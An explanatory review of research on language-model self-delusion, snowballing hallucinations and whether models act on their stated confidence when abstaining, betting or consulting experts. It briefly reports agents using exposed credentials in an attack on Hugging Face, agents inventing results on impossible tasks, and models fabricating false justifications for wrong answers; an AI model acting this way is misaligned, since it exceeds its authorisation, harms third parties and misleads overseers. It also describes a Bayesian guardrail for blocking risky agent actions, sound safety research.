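In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. If the user writes the first and third words and the model writes the second, the second word should not count as evidence about anything a human writer would have known, but ordinary next-token prediction uses it that way.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, give the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author in writing usually know who it was, so in the training text a name was good evidence of authorship. The model therefore goes on to write as if Maxwell were the author. This gives a mechanism for nostalgebraist's point that a tuned model treats what it makes up as an expert's testimony.

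Douglas and colleagues point out that neither more data of the same kind nor a larger model would help. The model may already forecast human documents perfectly. Its forecasts go wrong only when its own guess replaces something a knowledgeable person wrote.

### Where no error arises

Self-delusion requires a hidden common cause, something the model can't observe that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome. If the model can observe where the prize is, its pick adds no information about the location, so conditioning on the pick and intervening on it give the same forecast. Ortega and colleagues note that observations often identify the task, at least roughly, and that the error is then small. This is mostly the case for a model summarising a document in its prompt.

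The order of events matters too. Suppose an assistant waits for the player to choose a box and then puts the prize in it. The choice now determines the prize's location, so the player is right to be certain of it. Similarly, when a model writing a story picks a dog's name at random, that becomes the dog's name, and the model should use it in the next chapter.

The risk is greatest when the prompt contains little information about the hidden facts and the model can't look them up. For example, someone might ask a chatbot without a search tool about an obscure paper.

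### Training that removes the delusion

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy that uses two kinds of training signal. In factual teaching, which applies when something happens in the world, the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to that event, as in ordinary training. In counterfactual teaching, which applies when it is time to act, the model forecasts the expert's action and then samples its own, which goes into the history. The expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the model's loss depends on the probability it gave to that action. The expert's answer doesn't enter the history.

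The method works because every past action in the histories came from a model that couldn't see θ. The actions therefore carry no information about θ, and the forecast with the lowest log loss ignores them. In the game with the boxes, when a model has picked box 1, the prize is there half the time, so training on log loss leads the model to give that box a probability of 1/2.

The drawback is that an expert who knows the hidden facts has to be available for every position the model reaches. A library of recordings, however large, can't replace the expert, because once the model picks a different action from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer applies. Another recording that begins with the model's action may come from a game with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues left this as an open problem.

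Douglas and colleagues do without the expert by retraining the model on its own actions and their results. They imagine a trader who privately knows whether a stock will rise or fall, and always profits by buying or selling accordingly. Every purchase and every sale in the trader's records makes a profit, so a model trained on them predicts a profit from any trade it makes. But when the model trades at random, it loses half the time. After retraining on records of its own trades, it correctly predicts a 50% chance of profit. The researchers proved that repeated retraining eliminates this self-delusion, and reproduced the effect in small transformers trained on simple games.

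Retraining also corrects a related error, in which the hidden cause is the player's skill. In one of their games, a player chooses diamonds or hearts three times. Three diamonds always win, any other sequence that begins with a diamond loses, and any sequence that begins with a heart wins half the time. Among players who choose at random, those who begin with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart later. A model that learns from these players and then imitates the winners begins with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it always goes on to choose diamonds and win when it does. It begins with a diamond so rarely because its first choice is based on how often the random players won from there, not on how it would continue itself.

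Each round of retraining on the model's own winning games doubles the odds that it begins with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches 1.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that methods such as RLHF may improve chatbots partly by reducing these errors, though their experiments used only toy games. Ortega and colleagues warn that a model relearning from text that contains its own output will only confirm its delusions. Both claims can be true, because records of the model's own trades include its losses, while a web page that names Maxwell as the author includes no correction. Training on a model's own actions helps if the results come from the world or from someone who can check them.

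### Reasoning as a source of evidence

An ideal Bayesian reasoner would learn nothing from doing a sum on paper, because it would already know the answer to every sum. A real network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) cites theoretical work showing that, under standard assumptions, there are some problems a transformer can't solve in a single step, such as deciding whether a chain of flights connects two cities. If the model writes intermediate results, later steps can build on them. The written result is then new information for the model, even though every fact behind it was already in the prompt.

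In the formulas above, the factor P(a | θ) belongs in the calculation again, because the truth influenced what the model wrote, but it should reflect the model's own accuracy rather than an expert's. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a number is prime, then works through a check that gives the right verdict 95% of the time. If the verdict is "prime", the model should now be 95% confident. If it had written "prime" because of a coin toss, its confidence should still be 50%. The word in the context is the same in both cases, so a model can weight it properly only if it has some information about how the word got there.

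Writing out steps can help a model greatly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, 2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked for the total of selected words' numbers. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 failed when they had to add more than about six numbers in one reply. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, managed more than 100, and GPT-5 managed 2,176. The prompt contained all the information the models needed, so the written steps added computation but no new facts.

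*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked how gpt-oss-20b's decisions formed as it reasoned about moves in a small text maze, with a key to collect and a door to unlock. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 in the last quarter. When they transplanted reasoning from a different decision, the forced choice followed the transplanted text, so the choice depended heavily on the text.

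Not all of the reasoning necessarily affected the move. The model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, and when the model announced its choice, the preference had nearly always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The later text may record the decision more than it informs it. The transplant also shows a weakness, since the model followed reasoning written for another situation even though it still had the correct map. These results come from one model in one maze, so they can't show how common either pattern is.

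### Snowballing errors

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified wrong answers with false claims after answering before doing the computation. They asked the models three kinds of yes-or-no questions: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. Both models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, but ChatGPT was right on only 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on only 17%. After wrongly answering that 9,677 is not prime, for example, GPT-4 said that it equals 13 × 745.

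When shown their own false claims in new conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models had the information to reject most of these claims but made them anyway once a wrong answer was in the context.

The theory can also cover the flight questions, even though the prompt listed every flight and so no information was hidden. A person who writes "yes" before explaining the route has normally worked out the route first. That working is a hidden cause of the "yes", and the model hasn't done it. On this reading, snowballing is self-delusion about a computation. Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors, as this reading predicts. Among the wrong answers that remained, however, about 95% still contained a snowballed claim. A false step early in the reasoning could have the same effect as a false "yes".

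*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, in which a false premise or a repeated wrong answer strengthens a learned association between sequences of words, much as a mention of *The Lion King* makes "Elton John" more likely. This explanation does not involve inferring what a writer knew. If it is complete, who wrote the premise or the answer should make little difference.

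### A model's confidence in its own answer

An experiment at Google DeepMind is relevant to that prediction. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then let it change its answer, either showing its first answer or replacing it with "xx". In most versions they also gave it advice attributed to a fictitious second language model with a stated accuracy.

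A model's own answer gives it no new information, so showing Gemma its earlier answer should have had no effect. But Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the earlier answer was hidden and only 13.1% of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Gemma received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden, but with the answer visible it was overconfident by 0.21 and never changed its answer.

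Gemma did not simply copy the answer it was shown. When researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and showed it a wrong answer as its own, it switched about three-quarters of the time. It also did not resist advice in general, since contrary advice moved its confidence 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would when its own answer was hidden.

The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer 33.2% of the time, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden. A Bayesian would do the reverse, because its own answer gives it no new information, while another model's answer does if that model is better than chance.

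Similar words had different effects depending on their source, which counts against the simplest version of the association account. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the effect to a drive for self-consistency. The effect also fits a version of self-delusion. In human text, a speaker's earlier answer is better evidence of what that speaker knows and will say next than somebody else's answer is. A model that predicts the speaker would therefore stick to an answer only when it is the speaker's own. The experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

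### Long tasks and long answers

In longer tasks, a model's context can fill with its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running total over many turns and altered the history so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns with a clean history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is reasonable as a prediction about a document, because a page full of wrong sums probably continues with more of them.

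Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by their earlier errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the context, which would match the prediction of Douglas and colleagues' theory. Or the reasoning may not have used the history, since it didn't refer to the earlier answers. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

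A model's written record need not cause errors if each step is easy enough. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) had models write down a counter and read it back at every step. The counter stayed correct, whereas the running total used by Sinha and colleagues had failed. Each update to the counter only added one, while each update to the total required a lookup and a two-digit sum.

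Errors in long factual answers are the model's own rather than planted. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026), a single-author preprint, checked successive claims in answers from Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the smallest model, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In a model with 8 billion parameters, it was 1.71 times as likely. Some of this effect may arise because the model knows parts of a topic badly, but the pattern held when the analysis included only answers with both supported and unsupported claims.

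The title claims more than these figures support. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one was 0.74 in the smallest model and 0.29 in the larger one. Multiplying by the two factors puts the chance after an unsupported claim at about 0.80 in the smallest model and 0.50 in the larger one. The larger model did better in both situations, and the ratio grew because the chance of an unsupported claim fell by a larger proportion after a supported claim.

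Chakrabarti found that the entropy of the next-token distribution jumped when the model began an unsupported claim, then fell by half within a single token. The model's disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to fall by half. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was about 30% lower for unsupported claims that followed another unsupported claim than for those that started a run, and the later claims were nearly four times as common. A program that intervenes when entropy is high would therefore be more likely to catch the original guess than the claims the model builds on it.

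## Evidence that models do not act on the confidence they report

In the activation-steering experiment by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B abstained more when the researchers pushed its activations towards low confidence. Users normally can't see a model's activations, so they would have to predict its behaviour from the confidence it states or, with some models, the probabilities of its answer tokens. Several experiments have compared these measures with behaviour and found only a loose match. Many models behave almost the same way whether the penalty for a mistake is small or large.

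### Bets, searches and challenges

In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, from small open ones such as Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one experiment, the models bet on 366 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The researchers first asked each model for the probability of each event without showing it the site's forecast. They then presented that forecast as a market price, gave the model an imaginary $100 and asked for the bet that would maximise its utility.

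A bettor should back whichever side the market underprices. If utility is linear in money, the best bet is the whole $100. If utility is logarithmic, the best share of the money to bet on a side with price q and believed probability p is

(p − q)/(1 − q).

A model that gives an event 60% when the market gives it 45% should therefore bet about $27 on "yes".

The researchers first checked that the models could do this by having them bet on a fair coin when the market put the chance of heads at 25% or 75%. GPT-4o and both Gemini models placed exactly the right bet every time. GPT-4o mini, Mistral and Llama always picked the right side, though Llama got the amounts wrong. Only Gemma 2 9B picked the wrong side, in two of its four bets.

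On the Metaculus questions, no model bet in line with its own earlier forecast more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their own forecasts more often than not. A model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility were correlated at about 90%, so the bets were not random.

The betting prompt told the model to form a fresh estimate, so a bet that contradicts the old estimate could still match the new one. The model's belief would then be unstable, but the model would have acted on it. Pal and colleagues accept that models may have no fixed confidence. Comparing each bet with the estimate made in the same reply would show how often bets matched the new estimate but contradicted the old one. A sensible forecaster might also move towards the market price, since the price is evidence, but this would only shrink the bet, not reverse it. A model that moves from 60% to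 50% should still bet "yes" at a price of 45%.

The researchers also asked the models 400 trivia questions and told them to use a search tool, which would reliably return correct answers, only if they were unsure. They grouped the questions by confidence and calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if searching always becomes rarer as confidence rises and 0 if the two are unrelated. Most correlations were positive but moderate. They were close to zero for Mistral's stated confidence and for Llama's token probabilities. Models often answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero.

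In the last experiment, a user told the model that its answer was incorrect. A consistent model should abandon an answer more readily when it is less confident in it. Measured by the same kind of correlation, consistency was 0.88 for GPT-4o mini, 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Llama, it was 0.04 when the researchers used token probabilities as the measure of confidence, but 0.59 when they used the share of 100 sampled answers that agreed with its usual answer. Some of the apparent inconsistency therefore comes from how the researchers measured confidence.

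Across the three experiments, consistency had an average correlation of 0.17 with calibration and 0.51 with task performance. These figures are rough, because with only seven models a single rank correlation has to reach about 0.8 to be unlikely to occur by chance. Still, they suggest that developers can't assume a well-calibrated model will act on its confidence.

### Penalties for wrong answers

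Betting on world events requires a model to form an opinion, compare it with a price and choose an amount. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler task, a quiz in which the model can abstain. The scoring rule is the one from the earlier quiz example, in which a wrong answer loses λ points. The paper raises λ from 0.1 to 100, so the confidence a model needs for answering to be worthwhile, λ/(1 + λ), rises from 9% to 99%.

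The researchers ran this test, called RiskEval, on ten models. The prompt stated the penalty but not the threshold, and it asked for a numerical confidence along with the answer. As the penalty rose, stated confidence stayed the same, as it should, since a penalty doesn't make an answer any less likely to be right. But the abstention rate barely changed either, and the models still answered almost every question. A second prompt, which told them to use their confidence to decide and to reply "ABSTAIN" if they weren't confident enough, made almost no difference.

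The table gives two of the models' results on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, averaged over penalties (λ) of 10 or more. The researchers divided the scores by 1 + λ to make them comparable across penalties. After this division, a wrong answer subtracts between 0.91 and 0.99 and a right one adds at most 0.09, so a score is roughly the negative of the share of questions the model answered incorrectly.

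| | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.888 | 0.506 |
| Decisions that matched the best rule for that confidence | 40% | 19% |
| Score from the model's own decisions | −0.517 | −0.688 |
| Score if a program applied the rule to its stated confidence | −0.169 | −0.004 |
| Gain from the rule | 0.347 | 0.685 |

GPT-5-nano's stated confidence was about 50%, but it still answered with ten or more points at stake. A program that applied the threshold to that confidence would have avoided nearly all of the loss. The same rule would have helped Gemini 3 Flash less, because its stated confidence was about 50 percentage points too high on average and many wrong answers would have passed the threshold.

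Wang and colleagues take the gains as evidence that the models ignore useful information in their own confidence. The Humanity's Last Exam results don't establish this, because the rule scored below 0 with all ten models, and abstaining on every question would have scored 0. The results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, are better evidence. Averaged over all penalties, the rule raised GPT-5-nano's score from 0.156 to 0.264, and both scores are better than always abstaining.

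### Help at a guaranteed loss

Both experiments so far compare a model's actions with its reported confidence, which might be a poor guide to what the model believes. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) includes a condition in which confidence doesn't matter.

They gave seven open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, 2,291 multiple-choice questions. A model could answer for itself or consult an expert of stated accuracy, for a fixed fee plus a charge for waiting. A right answer earned 1 point from either source, and a wrong one earned 0. Consulting is worthwhile when

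confidence < expert's accuracy − fee − waiting charge.

With an 80% accurate expert, no fee and a waiting charge of 0.1, a model should consult the expert if it is less than 70% confident. At the highest waiting charge, 1.5 points, even a correct answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, while a wrong answer from the model scored 0. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8% to 94.1% of these trials.

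The models didn't respond sensibly to smaller changes either. Raising the waiting charge from 0 to 0.1 should have reduced consulting by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it rose by 12 to 14 points. Raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95%, with no charges, should have increased consulting by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. In five models, consulting went up when the only change to the prompt was a statement that the expert would reply after 0 seconds. The models seem to have reacted more to the mention of an expert and a wait than to the numbers.

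Every model still consulted more often when its confidence was lower, even after the researchers controlled for differences between conditions. They measured confidence from token probabilities in a separate prompt. When waiting was free, the models consulted on 38% to 98% of the questions they were least confident about and on 0% to 52% of those they were most confident about.

A follow-up tested eight models, seven of them small, on trivia questions, with a larger model as the expert. A program that applied the rule to each model's confidence earned 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the model's own choices. But a program that used only each model's overall accuracy gained just as much. The benefit came from taking the charges into account, and knowing which questions the model was unsure about added nothing.

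### Recognising a task that cannot be done

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that included unanswerable questions, such as those with false premises, missing details or unknown answers. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science, which reasoning models train on directly.

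A model that answers an unanswerable question may have failed to detect the problem, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. *AbstentionBench* measures whether the model abstains, so it can't by itself distinguish between the two. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain.

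In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately in an agent built on GPT-5.5. They took solvable tasks and made them impossible. In one, the agent has to recover eleven records from a system that only ever held five. The right response is to report the problem and stop.

The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 such tasks (84.4%) in a command-line environment. In only 26 (40.6%) did it meet the researchers' full standard, which was to identify the obstacle, invent no results, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. The researchers don't present the gap of 44 percentage points as a causal estimate, and some of it comes from the extra requirements. For example, an agent that noticed the missing records and stopped, but gave the wrong reason, would be counted as failing to act.

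A related example comes from OpenAI's investigation of the 2026 incident in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent acknowledged that using some exposed credentials might be unauthorised, but the activity continued.

The researchers narrowed the gap without retraining the model. They ran an automated search over the harness, the software around the model, including its prompts and stopping rules. On the tasks used in the search, the share of full successes rose from 45.3% to 93.8%. They gave credit for a notice of abandonment only when the agent filed it, not the harness. To check this rule, they built a harness that filed the notices automatically. It scored 0%, but would have scored 82.8% without the rule.

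The improvement didn't carry over to new tasks in a second environment, a simulated shop. The agent's success rate stayed at 25% on impossible tasks and fell from 59.4% to 28.1% on possible ones. The search had mostly made the agent quicker to give up. A separate search that also rewarded finishing possible tasks avoided this loss, but the agent succeeded on only two more of the 32 new impossible tasks.

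The agents did worst when the obstacle appeared only after they had started work. On new tasks of this kind in the shop, no version of the agent ever stopped correctly, even when the scoring ignored the reason it gave.

Chen and colleagues also asked agents once, in neutral terms, to reconsider their judgements about whether a task was possible. In the shop, 57.9% of wrong judgements became right, and only 2.5% of right ones became wrong. This was a mild test, but on this evidence the agent's judgement was sounder than its actions.

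### Responding to confidence and responding to stakes

These results don't necessarily contradict the steering experiment, which changed Gemma's confidence under fixed instructions. RiskEval measured something different, because it changed the penalty while confidence stayed the same.

A simple equation separates the two effects. Let C be a model's confidence and T the confidence it needs before it should answer, both in percent. Suppose that

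P(abstain) = σ(k + mT − nC),

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Here n is the effect of confidence, m is the effect of the stakes and k is a general tendency to abstain. A model that follows the decision rule has k = 0 and equal, large values of m and n, so that it switches from answering to abstaining where C equals T. A model that learned one fixed cut-off has a large n, but its m is zero.

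In the consulting experiment, individual models came close to using the fixed cut-off. Lower confidence predicted more consulting, while charges and the expert's accuracy had small effects or effects in the wrong direction. GPT-4o also had a cut-off when Kumaran and colleagues let it abstain without giving it a threshold. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

So uncertainty can change what a model does without any stated payoffs, as people who hold the second position would expect. But many of the models can't move the cut-off when the payoffs change, an ability that people who hold the third position consider essential.

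This resolves only part of the conflict, because Kumaran and colleagues also varied T. They told models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they raised from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and found that both the threshold and confidence had large effects on whether models abstained. Their experiment differs from the others in several ways.

| Experiment | How the prompt gave the stakes | Type of question | Models | Effect of changing the stakes |
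|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumaran and colleagues | A confidence threshold | Multiple choice | GPT-4o and three open models, 27 to 671 billion parameters | Large, though one model needed a new prompt |
| Wang and colleagues | A penalty | Multiple choice and open | Ten, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash | Almost none |
| You and colleagues | Charges and the expert's accuracy | Multiple choice | Seven open models, up to 32 billion parameters | Small, often in the wrong direction |

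### Thresholds, penalties and wording

The obvious explanation is that a model told to abstain below 90% confidence only has to compare two numbers, while a model told that a wrong answer loses 9 points must first calculate the 90% threshold.

A study by You and colleagues found some support for this in a task that used numbers instead of questions. The models identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. Given accuracies and charges, however, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time, where always choosing the same action would score 50%. When the prompt included both expected scores, they chose it 83.4% to 99.7% of the time.

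But poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation. RiskEval included two models that reason at length before answering and could easily divide 9 by 10. One of them, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, acted as its stated confidence required on only 12% of the hard questions at high penalties. And even when the consulting prompt included the expert's expected score, all seven models consulted more often after the first charge was added.

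*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used open-ended questions and stated the confidence threshold explicitly. It tested 12 saved versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The scoring rule comes from a proposal by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and abstaining earns the threshold. With a threshold of 75%, abstaining earns 0.75 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident.

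At that threshold, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the instruction and by 5.5 points without it. In the equation, the wording had a very large effect on k, but m was about zero.

A flat abstention rate near 90% could come from a model that follows the rule but gives almost all of its answers a less than 50% chance of being correct. Moon tested this by showing each model its own answer, stating the probability that it was correct, and asking whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where following the threshold scores 1 and ignoring it scores 0, the average was 0.037. Two other models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, so they could partly apply a threshold to a probability supplied to them.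 When they had to estimate the probability themselves, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

Wording also affected the models that did respond to thresholds. Kumaran and colleagues found that the threshold prompt they used for GPT-4o had no significant effect on Gemma 3 27B, so they had another model write 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%. They also left out Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when free to choose. These were reasonable steps for a study of how abstention works, since it can't be studied in a model that never abstains. But the results cover only models and prompts that already produced abstention, so they can't be used to estimate how common such behaviour is.

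Even GPT-4o's cut-off moved only part of the way to the threshold it was given. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, the most likely one always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model that followed the instruction would never abstain at that threshold. However, the prompt described abstaining as asking an all-knowing model for advice and mentioned no penalty for doing so, so asking on every question would have maximized accuracy.

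### Measures, formats and models

Some of the mismatches, such as the bets on the wrong side, could be due to how researchers measured confidence. Across the experiments by Pal and colleagues, average agreement with actions was highest for confidence from repeated sampling (0.61), followed by token probabilities (0.47) and stated confidence (0.36). Token probabilities were by far the worst calibrated of the three. RiskEval used only stated confidence, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might agree better with its decisions. But Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four of their models, even after accounting for token probabilities.

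A poor measure of confidence makes the effect of confidence, n, look smaller than it is, but it can't hide the effect of the stakes. No measure of confidence is needed to observe the flat abstention rates in RiskEval and Moon's experiment, or to observe a model consulting an expert at a guaranteed loss.

Question format also fails as a general explanation. Abstaining may be easier in a multiple-choice test, where it is one more numbered option, than in open questions, where the model has to stop answering. Moon's results suggest that this difference affects how often models abstain. But models in the consulting experiment did not adjust to the charges even though the questions were multiple choice, and RiskEval found the same flat abstention on GPQA Diamond, which is also multiple choice.

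The choice of models probably matters, since large models do better with explicit thresholds than small ones. Moon reports that in a study by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four still scored worse than if they had always abstained. Moon also summarises a multiple-choice study by Wu and colleagues, in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, but the increase was smaller than it should have been.

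Yet models from the same families appear in the evidence both for and against models acting on their confidence. Kumaran and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 and an instruction-tuned Qwen3-Next, while RiskEval found almost no response in DeepSeek-V3.2 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-Next. GPT-4o had a clear cut-off for abstaining, and how readily it gave way to a user closely tracked its confidence, but it bet against its own forecasts more often than not. So a model may use its confidence in some tasks but not others.

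Some newer models still have this problem. GPT-5.5, the model in the agent study, dates from April 2026. You et al. also ran a shorter version of their experiment on 46 models, including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. At the highest charge, 28 of the 46 consulted the expert on clearly more than 5% of questions, and 16 did so on clearly more than half. The 46 include small open models as well as frontier ones, so these counts don't give a failure rate for frontier models.

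The data best support the explanation that models learn a confidence cut-off that depends heavily on wording and, in most models, only weakly on the stakes. Difficulty with arithmetic widens the mismatch between reported confidence and action in small models, and poor measures of confidence make the mismatch look larger than it is. It is less clear why large models respond to thresholds in some experiments but ignore penalties in RiskEval, because those experiments also differ in their wording, questions and models.

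### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One experiment could settle this by giving the same models the same questions and stating the same stakes either as confidence thresholds or as penalties. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% are equivalent to penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, so the best decision at any given confidence is the same in either form. The researchers would test both forms on multiple-choice and open versions of each question, and word the option to abstain the same way throughout. They would also need questions on which the models abstain about half the time, because an abstention rate that starts at 93%, as in one of Moon's conditions, has little room to rise.

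If the models struggle to convert a penalty into a confidence threshold, abstention should rise with the threshold but not with the equivalent penalty, and the difference should disappear when the prompt gives the conversion. If the models use a fixed cut-off, changing the threshold or the penalty should have little effect, although the models would still abstain more often when less confident. If only the measures of confidence are at fault, abstention should rise with both the threshold and the penalty, whichever measure the researchers use.

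With open models, the researchers could also steer confidence at each threshold. A small change in confidence should alter the decision only on questions where the model's confidence is already close to its cut-off. If the model applies the stated threshold, steering should affect questions it is about 50% confident in when the threshold is 50%, and questions it is about 90% confident in when the threshold is 90%. If the cut-off is fixed, steering should affect the same questions at every threshold.

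## What would have to change for uncertainty to act

Many models abstain or ask for help more often when their confidence is low, but the confidence level at which they do so depends more on the wording of the prompt than on the stakes. To deal with this, some engineers leave the model unchanged and write a program that uses its confidence to make the decision. Others change what training rewards, so that the model might learn to decide well by itself. Both approaches can produce a system that behaves differently when it is unsure, but only a change in training could make that behaviour come from the model itself.

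### Rules that read a confidence signal

The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes many programs that act on a confidence signal. In one, UALA, the model drafts an answer and the program calls a search tool only if the draft is too uncertain. Another, MUR, tracks uncertainty through a long chain of reasoning and uses extra computation on the steps where uncertainty is high. According to the survey, MUR cut computation by more than half and still improved accuracy.

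The right action can depend on where the uncertainty comes from, since a search won't clear up an ambiguous request. The survey describes work in which an agent first diagnoses whether it lacks knowledge, lacks ability or has received an unclear query. Other methods choose which question to ask the user. UoT selects the question with the highest expected information gain, while Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Uncertainty in LLMs*, choose clarifying questions by their effect on calibration error. Both quantities differ from the value of information, which is zero if no answer would change the system's next action.

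A signal that works for one rule can also be useless for another. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence in each attempt at an easy question and 40% in each attempt at a hard one, and is right at those rates. A program could use this calibrated signal to abstain on hard questions, but not to choose between several attempts at the same hard question, since they all have a confidence of 40%. Zhang and colleagues report that methods with good overall calibration often have this weakness, and that an overconfident signal can be better for choosing between attempts if it separates right ones from wrong ones.

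### One controller, step by step

Moon built a simple controller of this kind to compare with the decisions that models make for themselves. It works as follows.

1. The program asks a question and tells the model never to abstain, so the model gives its best answer.
2. In a new conversation, the program asks the model whether that answer is correct. It reads the probability of "correct" from the model's output distribution, and averages over both orders of the two options in case the model favours one position.
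3. The program converts this probability into a chance of being right, using questions that the researcher has already graded. If answers with a raw score near 0.95 were right 70% of the time, for example, 0.95 becomes 0.7.
4. The program gives the answer if the converted number is above the threshold t, and abstains otherwise.

Raising the threshold can never make this system answer more questions. The models' own decisions were not consistent in this way. When the prompt did not spell out how to abstain, no fixed set of beliefs could explain one model's decisions on up to 40% of the questions. For example, it would decline a question at a low threshold but answer it at a higher one.

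Since an abstention earns t points under Moon's scoring rule, the average gain over always abstaining is

share of questions answered × (accuracy on those questions − t).

At a threshold of 0.75, a system that answers 40% of the questions with 85% accuracy gains 0.04 points per question. With 70% accuracy, it loses 0.02.

Moon compared the controller with the models' own decisions when the prompt allowed only an answer or "I abstain". When the graded questions in step 3 came from the same mix as the test, the controller was clearly better at a threshold of 0.5, but its advantage was uncertain at 0.75 and small at 0.9. When Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the controller did worse than the models alone at a threshold of 0.75.

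The conversion in step 3 is the weak point. A raw score that corresponds to an 80% chance of being right about well-known trivia might correspond to 60% for questions about a little-known novelist, and the program cannot detect the difference. The gain Wang and colleagues found from imposing a threshold on models' stated confidence could depend just as much on the choice of questions.

As with other outside programs, the model and the program act on uncertainty only when combined. For a user who always uses them together, uncertainty does change what the system does, but in the way the third position describes.

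### Keeping the predictor apart from the decision

Some researchers want this division to be permanent. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guardrail for AI agents. A predictor estimates the probability that an agent's next action would violate a safety specification, and a rule blocks the action if the probability is too high. The predictor doesn't know which hypothesis about the world is true, so the researchers look for a cautious hypothesis that is still plausible given the evidence. They derive conditions under which the estimate from that hypothesis is an upper bound on the true risk.

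Suppose the predictor assigns a posterior probability of 0.9 to a hypothesis on which an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm, and 0.1 to a second hypothesis on which the chance is 50%. The posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 5%. A rule that blocks actions above 10% would allow this action if it used the average, but a cautious version that used the second hypothesis would block it. If the predictor were certain that the risk was 5%, both versions would allow the action. The cautious rule therefore takes into account epistemic uncertainty that the average hides, and it would allow the action once evidence had made the second hypothesis implausible.

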